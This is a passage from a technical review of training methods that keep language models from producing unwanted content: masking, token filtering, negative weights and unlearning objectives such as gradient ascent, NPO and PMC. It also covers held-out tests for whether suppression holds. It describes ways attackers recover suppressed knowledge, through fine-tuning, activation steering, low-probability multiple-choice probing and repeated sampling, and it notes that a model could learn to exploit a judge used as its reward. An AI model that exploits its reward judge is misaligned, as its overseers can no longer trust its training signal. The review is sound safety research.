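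The method was also sensitive to the amount of special documents and the model. Ten million tokens of these documents had little effect, 300 million worked best, and with 1.8 billion, harmful advice rose again to 38%. One possible reason is that models are poor at learning conditions and negations from documents, so many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems may teach the misbehaviour more strongly than the limits on it. The method didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced the broader misbehaviour but barely reduced harmful advice. Part of the effect did not depend on the documents' subject. Documents on harmless themes, such as a mode in which the AI relates every question to baking, lowered harmful advice by 9 percentage points on average and broader misbehaviour by 13.

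Plain inoculation prompting did as well or better in these fine-tuning tests, with less harmful advice and a similar rate of broader misbehaviour. The results were closer under reinforcement learning, where the team rewarded the model for dangerous answers. When the documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, every training run stayed close to zero outside quarantine mode, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions then brought back some of the misbehaviour in the midtrained models, but hardly any in the models with inoculation prompts, because the format had become an unintended second marker. Tests of conditional training therefore need prompts that share the training data's incidental features, such as formatting, as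 well as its vocabulary.

### Zero weight on selected tokens

Masking avoids teaching the dangerous text under any prompt. The method of Wang and colleagues, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), sorts tokens into low-risk and high-risk and minimises

loss = −(sum of ln P over low-risk tokens) − (sum of f over high-risk tokens)

In the masked version, f = 0. In the unlikelihood version, f = ln(1 − P), which penalises the model more as it gives a high-risk token more probability. The model reads every token in both versions. To predict a calm reply to an insult, it has to use the insult, so it can learn to recognise toxic text without being trained to write it.

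The toxicity experiment used the same 4 billion tokens as the full-weight version of OLMo 1B. The team masked the Reddit sentences that the classifier rated possibly or definitely toxic. They gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored its greedy answers. They also fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activations to see how well the activations separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

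The masked model wrote much less toxic text than the full-weight model and was better at recognising it. A version trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences recognised toxicity no better than the original model, so the improvement came from the toxic text rather than from Reddit text in general. The pattern remained after a short round of instruction training. In a smaller experiment with between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic documents, toxic output still rose with the amount of toxic data under masking, though far less than at full weight. One possible cause is toxic text that was not labelled and therefore not masked.

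The second experiment used TOFU's invented authors, with the names as the high-risk tokens. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on the answers alone. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were correct, which shows what the model still learned.

| Training | Replies with a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (names mostly copied from the questions) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
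| Full weight | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Zero weight on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood penalty on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Masking the names reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter, but the model still learned a lot about people it almost never named.

That is a good result if the name is the dangerous part, but it points to a risk with weapon recipes. If a developer masked only the names of the chemicals, the model would still train at full weight on the quantities, temperatures and order of the steps. It could also learn from context which chemicals the text was about. Masking stops a model from training to produce only the words that are masked, so the label has to cover all the content that the developer wants to keep out.

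### Filtering a whole subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, gave zero weight to a whole subject, medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. A classifier labelled each token of educational web text as medical or not, and the researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on that text.

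Rathi and Radford compared two treatments of the medical tokens. Masking gives the tokens zero weight but lets the model read them, as in SLUNG. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but a model that reads medical text may still learn something about medicine. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the sentences. The usual alternative to both is to drop whole documents, which also discards their harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that, at equal loss on medical articles, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

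Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown from token removal. They measured a filtered model's loss on medical articles, then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train the filtered model. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold at the same size. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

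Rathi and Radford warn against taking such figures alone as evidence of lost ability, because masking "privileges" the loss. The loss on medical text measures how well the model predicts medical tokens, and masking removes the training signal for predicting them. The loss would therefore get worse even if the model had learned medical facts by reading and could use them to answer a question. This is the same gap between loss and behaviour as in the previous section, but here the training method causes it.

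They also tested the models' answers. In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to produce a letter, and those letters were never masked. The filtered models scored around chance on two collections of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects. They then trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. The main text reports that token filtering made answers about 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent; a figure caption gives factors of up to 20 for correctness and 3 for the other two. Both sets of figures show a real loss of ability, but they are far smaller than the compute figure of 7,000, which measures something different. A developer who quoted only the compute figure would give the wrong impression of how much the answers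 had changed.

The filtered models still wrote about medicine, repeating medical words from the question but almost always using them wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. If filtering for a dangerous subject had the same effect, the measured generation rate would depend heavily on the judge. A judge that flags anything resembling a recipe might find almost no improvement, while one that checks whether the recipe works might find a large one. Since a wrong procedure can still injure the person who follows it, a developer may want to report both rates.

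Two further tests found a difference between masking and removal. In the first, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the model on medical text, as an attacker might, until it caught up with an unfiltered one. They used RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished model, as the baseline. At the largest model size, catching up took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after removal. The masked model therefore needed about a quarter of the tokens that the model with removal needed. This fits the concern that a model still learns something from text it reads but isn't trained to predict.

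In the second, they trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

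Removing the unwanted text worked, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that including more of it made safety training easier. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the kind of text. Toxic language consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless contexts, so a model needs examples to recognise it. A model that has never trained on medical tokens, however, can refuse whenever the input contains unfamiliar ones. This approach works only for refusing a whole subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble allowing one and forbidding the other.

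When the team randomly flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In large models, a stricter filtering threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text from the training data and raises the model's loss on such text.

According to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, most leading developers already do some basic filtering. Outsiders can't always judge these filters, because some reports leave out the details. Wang and colleagues note that the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma describe removing toxic or sexual material without disclosing the exact criteria. Two studies from 2025, one by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and the other *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers including some at the UK AI Security Institute, targeted knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological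 and nuclear weapons. Both filtered whole documents, and Rathi and Radford summarise the results as a strong and lasting reduction in the models' capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 6.9-billion-parameter model resisted fine-tuning attacks about ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training, but it was not protected against a user who supplied the missing information in the prompt. These studies come closer to real hazards than studies of medical text do, but resistance to fine-tuning doesn't measure how often a model generates dangerous text.

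### Negative weight and its cost to harmless text

Two common ways to push down a token's probability P differ sharply once P is small. The unlikelihood penalty, −ln(1 − P), falls by only 0.01 nats when P drops from 1% to 0.01%, so it puts little pressure on tokens that are already rare. A negative weight of −1 instead adds ln P to the loss, which falls by 4.6 nats for the same drop and for every further hundredfold drop. Training can therefore keep lowering its reported loss indefinitely by making dangerous tokens rarer, long after this makes any difference to people reading the answers.

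Both penalties can suppress harmless text too. With a weight of −1, a perfectly trained model would push a token's probability towards zero in any context where the classifier flags it more than half the time, which would also suppress its harmless uses there. With a weight of −2, this would happen wherever the classifier flags the token more than a third of the time.

The unlikelihood version of SLUNG showed a mild form of this drawback. Wang and colleagues penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because also penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly degraded the model. Perplexity on general text was about 10.8 for every version, but on harmless Reddit text, which most resembled the toxic material, it was 17.9 with the penalty, 17.1 with masking and 17.4 at full weight. The difference between the penalty and masking is only about 0.04 nats per token. It is also not a clean comparison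 of weights, because the possibly toxic sentences had full weight in the unlikelihood version and zero weight in the masked one.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) gave selected tokens a true negative weight of −1. It chose them using influence functions, rather than by whether they looked toxic. These functions estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change the probability of a particular output. Each token's score was its estimated influence on a set of toxic continuations minus its influence on harmless ones. Without the subtraction, common words and punctuation scored highly. *IF-GUIDE* selected tokens with scores in the top 1%, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.

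They trained several small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, passing over it four times. The test drew 25 samples per prompt for up to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with top-p sampling at 0.9. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the chance of at least one toxic sample in 25 was:

| Treatment | At least one toxic sample in 25 | Perplexity on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
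| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO after training | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Negative weight (IF-Guide) | 6.5% | 22.2 |

These figures only set a lower limit on the generation rates. A 59.1% chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples requires an average rate of at least 3.5% per sample, and a 6.5% chance requires at least 0.27%. The actual averages could be much higher if a few prompts produce most of the toxic text.

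As a side effect, perplexity on harmless web text rose by the equivalent of 0.17 nats per token, and by 0.25 nats for a Llama model of similar size. Coalson and colleagues expect the increase to shrink with larger training sets, but they did not test this.

They also varied the weight in a 410-million-parameter model, which provides the most direct evidence on the scale of weights. The chance of at least one toxic sample was 57.5% with ordinary training, about 26% at zero weight and 9% at −1. Zero weight therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the total reduction, and it barely raised perplexity. With the names in TOFU, the share was more than nine tenths. Below −1, training broke down. The models repeated tokens endlessly, and their toxicity scores rose above 80%. A developer watching only the reported loss might have missed this failure, because the loss can keep falling as the penalised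 tokens become less likely.

The measured reduction depended as much on the classifier as on the training weight. Detoxify, the classifier behind these figures, mostly detects open abuse. The team rescored the same answers from the 1-billion-parameter model with a classifier trained to recognise implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. By this measure, the chance of at least one toxic sample fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a factor of 2.4 instead of 9. Much of the toxic text the model had stopped writing was open abuse.

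Coalson and colleagues conclude that their models never develop the internal features of toxicity that ordinary training produces, but one of their experiments complicates this. They found a direction in the model's final-layer activations that distinguishes toxic prompts from harmless ones. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction raised the chance of toxic output to 100%. They interpret the direction as suppressing toxicity. If so, an attacker with access to the model's weights could reverse the suppression, which would not be possible if the model had never learned to write such text.

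A negative weight also worked on models that had already finished ordinary training. Fine-tuning them on up to 800 million more tokens with the same penalty cut the chance of a toxic sample by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, depending on the model. Perplexity on harmless text rose by at most 0.5%, far less than when the penalty was applied from the start of training.

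## Training a model to forget: what the objective lowers and where the probability goes

Under reading (b), a developer trains a finished model to stop producing the answers in a forget set. Gradient ascent, the simplest forget objective, lowers the probability of those answers but doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the probability may move to harmless text, gibberish or a paraphrase of the same content.

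### Three forget objectives

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x, and P₀(y | x) the probability before unlearning began. Training then minimises one of these:

gradient ascent = average of ln P(y | x) over the forget set

gradient difference = gradient ascent − λ × (average of ln P(y | x) over the retain set)

NPO = (2/β) × average of ln[1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β] over the forget set

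Gradient ascent rewards any change that makes the listed answer less likely, whatever the model writes in its place. Gradient difference also rewards good predictions on the retain set, weighted by λ. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) rewards lowering the answer's probability relative to its starting value, with less reward for each further drop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) derives NPO from DPO by leaving out the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one.

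### Why gradient ascent ends in gibberish

Like the loss with negative token weights described earlier, the gradient ascent objective has no lower limit, and each hundredfold drop in an answer's probability lowers the objective by the same amount.

The size of each training step makes this worse. In both ordinary training and gradient ascent, the push on the target token's raw score is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the token's current probability. Ordinary training raises P, so it slows down as P approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers P, so the push grows from 0.02 when P is 0.98 to 0.99 when P is 0.01, and stays near 1 after that. The probability of a well-memorised answer hardly changes at first, and the strongest pushes come after the model has stopped producing it. Because the model uses the same parameters for all its text, these pushes also damage its other text.

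Zhang and colleagues observed this collapse in Llama 2 7B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When they used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the model came closest to a reference model trained the same way but without the forget set at the sixth training step, then deteriorated sharply. The best step to stop at varied between runs with no clear pattern, so a developer could not choose it in advance.

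Adding a retain set helps less than you might expect from the formula, because the forget term can fall without limit while the retain term can't. Suppose λ is 1 and training raises the loss on the forget set by 100 nats per token and the loss on the retain set by 10. If all answers have the same length, this greatly improves the objective, even though a rise of 10 nats multiplies the retain set's perplexity by 22,000. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent still led to collapse when they added a retain term.

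NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by a weight:

W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For a 50-token answer, it falls as follows:

| Fall in the answer's probability | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 0.09 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁰-fold | 0.46 | 1 | 0.18 | about 0 |
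| 10²⁰-fold | 0.92 | 1 | 0.02 | about 0 |

The NPO loss also has a lower limit of zero, so its training curve flattens out instead of falling forever. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that under gradient ascent, the distance a model's parameters travel grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof covers logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, with nearly unrelated training examples. Their TOFU experiments suggest that language models behave similarly. When the task was to forget 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term produced a model that passed their test of resemblance to the reference model. That model typically answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong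 facts.

The researchers were surprised that increasing the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, though a weight of 5 made it worse. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. A reference model would also write fluent but wrong answers, so a method that destroys fluency moves the model further from the reference model, even as it raises the loss on the forget set.

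### Gradient ascent in image classifiers

Gradient ascent may lack a good stopping point for a more basic reason. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in image classifiers, where it was practical to train 100 reference models and compare their predictions with those of 100 unlearned models. Their main experiments trained ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images.

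Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it, with or without extra training on the retain set. Some settings appeared to work on a forget set of ten random images, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the final score, which a developer without a reference model can't do. In one of the better cases, alternating ascent with retain-set training improved forgetting without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute of full retraining.

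Part of the explanation is that a reference model, which never trained on the forget set, should classify a randomly drawn set of those images about as well as any other new images. For a random set of 1,000 images, there is at most a 1.3% chance that the reference model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by five percentage points or more. Gradient ascent keeps lowering accuracy on the forget set, so that accuracy soon falls below the reference model's.

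Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analysed logistic regression with related examples in the forget and retain sets. In some cases, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moved the model away from the retrained solution from the first step, so stopping early didn't help. In a small example with a nonlinear model, the same method led to a worse solution that later training on the retain set couldn't fix.

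These results don't show that gradient ascent fails in language models. A developer who wants to remove weapon recipes may only care that the model doesn't write them, not whether it resembles a model that never saw them. Such a forget set also isn't a random sample of the training data. The analysis of related examples could still matter, because dangerous biology overlaps heavily with the ordinary biology in a retain set, but this hypothesis needs testing on language models.

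### The squeezing effect

Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, lowering one must raise others. Gradient ascent doesn't share the gain out evenly. If we treat each whole answer as one option with its own score, a single step of size η makes these changes:

listed answer: score falls by η × (1 − its probability)

every other answer: score rises by η × (its own probability)

The likeliest alternative therefore gets the largest rise. It then has a higher probability, so its next rise is larger still. Starting from four invented answers and taking steps with η = 1 gives:

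| Answer | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answer | 50% | 32.4% | 4.3% | 0.15% |
| Closest alternative | 30% | 43.3% | 74.9% | 93.2% |
| Third answer | 15% | 18.6% | 16.9% | 5.6% |
| Fourth answer | 5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The third and fourth answers gain a little at first but end up less likely than they began, because the closest alternative takes probability from them. Most of this shift happens between the third and fifth steps, when the listed answer loses only 4 percentage points while the closest alternative gains 18.

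If the closest alternative is a paraphrase of the listed answer and the other two are harmless, the dangerous share rises from 80% to 93%. If the closest alternative is harmless and the third answer is the paraphrase, the dangerous share falls from 65% to 6%. The loss on the listed answer rises from 0.7 to 6.5 nats in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the loss which one happened.

The name "squeezing effect" comes from work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland on fine-tuning. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) breaks the influence of one training step on another answer into three factors: the gap between the model's current probabilities and those the loss rewards, the normalisation that keeps probabilities summing to 1, and how similarly the network processes the two answers. The table includes only the first two. If the network processes a paraphrase much like the listed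 answer, lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other. This counteracts the squeezing effect, and which effect is stronger depends on the model.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, argues that fully suppressing an answer necessarily moves some probability to text with the same meaning. Normalisation alone guarantees only that the probability moves to other text, whatever that text means. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), a squeeze in one step need not continue over a whole training run, particularly when the model is also learning from positive examples. Finding out where the probability goes therefore requires measuring it during real unlearning.

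### Paraphrases that survive unlearning

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues made such measurements on TOFU. They call it "spurious unlearning" when a model scores well on the usual measures but still expresses the content. Their two main examples, the repeated "always" and the reply "She mainly writes in English", come from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that had been trained to forget 20 authors.

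Gradient ascent produced the repeated "always" in answer to a question about the professions of one author's parents. All three standard scores were 0.00, which on these measures means perfect forgetting. NPO produced the reply about English. The original answer's probability dropped, and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The reply and the original share only the words "writes in English", which include the single word that states the fact, so most of the drop in ROUGE-L comes from losing the author's name and the phrase about reaching a global audience.

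To find out whether such cases are common, the team collected varied answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A language model judged how close each answer's meaning was to the original. The top 20% were the closest. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below them and well above a reference model's.

They also tracked the probability of each group during training. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of the top group as they suppressed the listed answers. Gradient ascent later drove that probability down as the model broke down, while NPO kept it high.

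This pattern fits the weights in NPO's formula, which protect the model from collapse by almost stopping training on the listed answer once it has become rare. Any paraphrase that has gained probability by then keeps that gain.

The evidence is limited because it concerns invented authors and the similarity scores depend on a judge. The tracked answers also came from the original model, so the probability curves can't show whether unlearning made any new wording likely. The team used greedy decoding for the two examples and described it as a stricter test than sampling, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found leaks in sampled answers that greedy decoding had missed.

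### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Probability can also move in the wrong direction when the developer gives the model an answer to prefer. DPO lowers its loss by widening this gap:

ln P(preferred answer) − ln P(rejected answer)

The gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers can widen while both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 40% to 10% and the rejected one from 30% to 0.1%. The gap grows from 0.3 to 4.6 nats, so the loss falls, but the combined probability of all other answers rises from 30% to about 90%. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one.

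They first trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In Gemma 2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained.

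They then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers and a judge labelled them as refusals or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and another model broke ties. DPO had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Requests refused before DPO | Requests refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
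| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the requests used in training, and the rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the rejected text was also safe. On these pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another by making the second less likely, as in the example of "No" and "Never". Training only on these pairs reduced refusals, and so did training on the pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

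Razin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two answers inside the model. A model represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and these vectors often reflect the tokens' meaning. Training moves probability towards tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the first coordinate measures agreement and the second how ordinary a word is. The preferred token, "No", might be (−2, 1) and the rejected token, "Never", (−2.5, 0). Their difference is (0.5, 1), which points slightly towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. "Yes", at (2, 1), lines up with that difference better than "Nope", at (−2, 0.5), so "Yes" gains more.

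For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = (S₊ · S₋) − (S₊ · S₊)

Here S₊ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position of the preferred answer, S₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each internal vector freely. The score still predicted what happened when the team trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Models trained on higher-scoring groups lost more probability on the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop.

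Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when more were kept, the refusal rate dropped again. Adding the ordinary loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO worked without filtering on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a range of models.

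The result dates from October 2024, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Later work has found related effects in other settings and points to other causes. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeeze in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model but still produce large, noisy updates. This matches the late steps in the table of four answers, where penalizing an answer whose probability was already near zero mostly raised the probability of the most likely answer. But two similar refusals that a model has just written are not easy negatives, so a filter for either problem could miss the other. Ren also describes a related effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of sampled answers, and proposes exempting certain tokens in the bad answers from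 the penalty.

### Giving the probability somewhere to go

Some methods try to control where the probability moves. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on safe answers, to redirect part of each update. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) instead makes the model's most likely tokens about equally likely, so that the probability doesn't all move to one synonym. It can also make all of those tokens less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. But equal probabilities don't guarantee safe text. If eight of the ten most likely continuations are dangerous, a model that samples evenly from those ten still writes a dangerous one 80% of the time.

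Li and colleagues include the likely alternatives in what the model has to forget. They call this bootstrapping, because the model's own predictions supply the extra targets. In the token version, BS-T, each position in a forgotten answer contributes

(1 − μ) × ln P(listed token) + μ × sum of q(v) × ln P(v) over the k likeliest tokens v

where q is the model's current distribution over those k tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, and μ sets how much they count. Training lowers this quantity. Under plain gradient ascent, the score of an alternative v rises by η × P(v) in one step. Under BS-T it rises by η × P(v) × (1 − μ/M), where M is the combined probability of the k tokens. If μ is 0.5 and M is 0.95, the rise is a little less than half as large. The formula by itself therefore slows the squeeze and reverses it only if μ is greater than M. In the team's runs, however, the probability of both the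 listed answers and their likely alternatives fell steadily.

The sequence version, BS-S, samples whole, high-confidence answers from the model for each forget-set question and adds them to the forget set. A developer can do this once before training or repeat it as the model changes.

The table's TOFU columns show a combined score for forgetting and general ability, where higher is better. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous knowledge, and guessing scores 0.25. MMLU is a general knowledge exam. All the unlearning methods also trained on a retain set.

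| Method | TOFU, 20 authors, 1B model | TOFU, 10 authors, 8B model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
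| Reference model | 0.64 | 0.62 | – | – | – |

BS-S does best on TOFU, but its lead over NPO varies. When the 8B model was trained to forget 20 authors, BS-S scored 0.64 and NPO scored 0.63. On WMDP, every method brings the biology score close to guessing, and BS-S's main advantage over NPO is that it preserves more of the model's general knowledge, though RMU preserves slightly more.

None of these figures measures how often a model generates the unwanted text. The forgetting part of the TOFU score measures memorisation and probability for known answers and their paraphrases, and WMDP tests which letter the model chooses in multiple-choice questions. A language-model judge provided more direct evidence. It rated the bootstrapped 8B model's answers as more natural and less similar to the originals than those of the other methods compared.

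### Training on the model's own samples

A more radical approach drops the listed answers altogether. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, call theirs Partial Model Collapse (PMC). Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on their own output. PMC causes it deliberately, but only for the questions in the forget set:

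1. The model writes n answers to a forget-set question.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score r. In the experiments, r is 1 minus the answer's ROUGE-L overlap with the model's original greedy answer.
3. The method picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). A small τ makes the highest-scoring answer almost certain to win.
4. The model trains on the chosen answer with the ordinary loss, along with retain-set examples.
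5. The process repeats with new samples from the updated model.

PMC lowers an ordinary loss, so it doesn't tend to diverge the way gradient ascent does. It raises the probability of whichever sampled answer the reward favours.

Suppose 95% of a model's answers to a question are dangerous. In each round, the method samples answers in pairs, picks a harmless one from each pair if there is one, and fits the model perfectly to the picked answers. A dangerous answer is picked only if both answers in the pair are dangerous, so each round squares the dangerous share. It falls from 95% to 90%, 81%, 66%, 44%, 19%, 4% and 0.1%. If the model never gives a harmless answer, the share stays at 100%. Scholten and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect fitting and some initial chance of a highest-reward answer, the model eventually gives only highest-reward answers.

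They tested how well three models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, could forget 20 TOFU authors. PMC balanced forgetting and general ability better than gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or training on "I don't know". They also drew 100 answers to each question and recorded the one closest to the truth. By this measure, PMC leaked much less than DPO and NPO. Training on "I don't know" also did well, but much of the information came back when they forced the model to begin with "The answer is:". PMC leaked much less under that test as well.

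Two further tests found side effects of targeting listed answers. In ordinary Wikipedia text, NPO lowered the probability of tokens that also appear in the forget set by 0.12 on average, relative to a reference model, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. PMC caused no systematic change. The second test used 84 of the forget-set questions, rewritten as multiple choice with the correct answers reworded. After NPO, when one option was extremely unlikely, it was usually the correct one, so an attacker could recover the fact by choosing the option with the lowest probability, and therefore the highest loss.

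The weak point is the reward function, which scores wording rather than whether an answer reveals the fact. "She mainly writes in English" would earn about 0.8 out of 1 on the overlap score that Li and colleagues reported, although it reveals the fact. Repeating the original sentence with "French" in place of "English" would earn less than 0.1, although that hides the fact. The main tests also use ROUGE-L, so they can reward the same change of wording. PMC's answers often turned into invented facts, generic refusals or gibberish, and Scholten and colleagues leave better rewards to future work. For dangerous text, a developer could use a judge as the reward function, though the model might then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

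Training on samples targets the generation rate more directly because that rate is an average over samples. A fixed forget set covers only the wordings someone wrote down, while sampling finds other wordings as often as the model produces them. With ten samples per question, a paraphrase the model gives 30% of the time has a 97% chance of appearing at least once. One it gives 0.1% of the time has a 1% chance, so rare leaks can remain after many rounds. Both BS-S and PMC sample answers only to forget-set questions, but a user may ask for the same information in a different way.

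## Held-out prompts: whether suppression reaches beyond the training examples

After unlearning, a model can withhold the answer to every question in the forget set and still give the same answers when asked differently. Developers can test for this with held-out prompts, which are not used in training. To support a claim that the model no longer gives 200 specific answers, a developer needs prompts that ask for those answers in new ways. A broader claim about all answers of that kind also requires prompts that ask for answers that were never in the forget set.

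### What a held-out prompt has to change

Changing a word or two of a training question isn't enough, because the model processes both versions almost identically. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where did Mara Velt grow up?", about an invented novelist, with the answer "Prague". A developer could vary the prompt in five ways:

| What changes | Held-out prompt | What would reveal the fact |
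|---|---|---|
| Wording | A request to describe the city of her childhood | Prague |
| Question format | Her biography, cut off just before the city | Prague |
| Language | The same question in Hindi | Prague, in Hindi |
| A related fact | "Which river runs through Mara Velt's home town?" | The Vltava |
| A similar document | The opening of a newspaper profile that is not in the forget set | Any mention of a Prague childhood |

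These changes can give very different results. Krishnan and colleagues' small models, for example, answered "I don't know" to direct questions but still completed the biographies. Questions about related facts are harder to design, since a wrong answer may only mean the model could never work out the right one. *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, a summary of a framework for generating such tests, recommends building them from knowledge the model showed before unlearning. It also reports that unlearning usually disrupts the internal pathways the model uses to answer direct questions, but that the model often reaches the fact by another route when a question needs several steps. Each prompt also needs more than one sample, because Reisizadeh and colleagues found that repeated sampling brings back answers that seemed forgotten.

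### Splitting by sentence, by fact or by source

Suppose a developer has 100 facts about invented authors, each stated in 10 sentences, and sets aside a random 20% of the sentences for testing. For a given test sentence, the chance that none of the other nine sentences about the same fact is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Training has therefore already targeted practically every answer in the test. The model may pass because eight training sentences taught it to avoid "Prague" after "Mara Velt". Passing doesn't show whether the model would also suppress a fact missing from the forget set, such as the title of Velt's first novel.

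Splitting by fact keeps all ten sentences about Prague on the same side of the train-test split. The developer trains on 80 facts and tests on the other 20, so no test answer was a training target. Splitting by source keeps each document on one side, which matters because two paragraphs from the same manual or article often share facts and phrases. Documents that share copied text also have to stay together.

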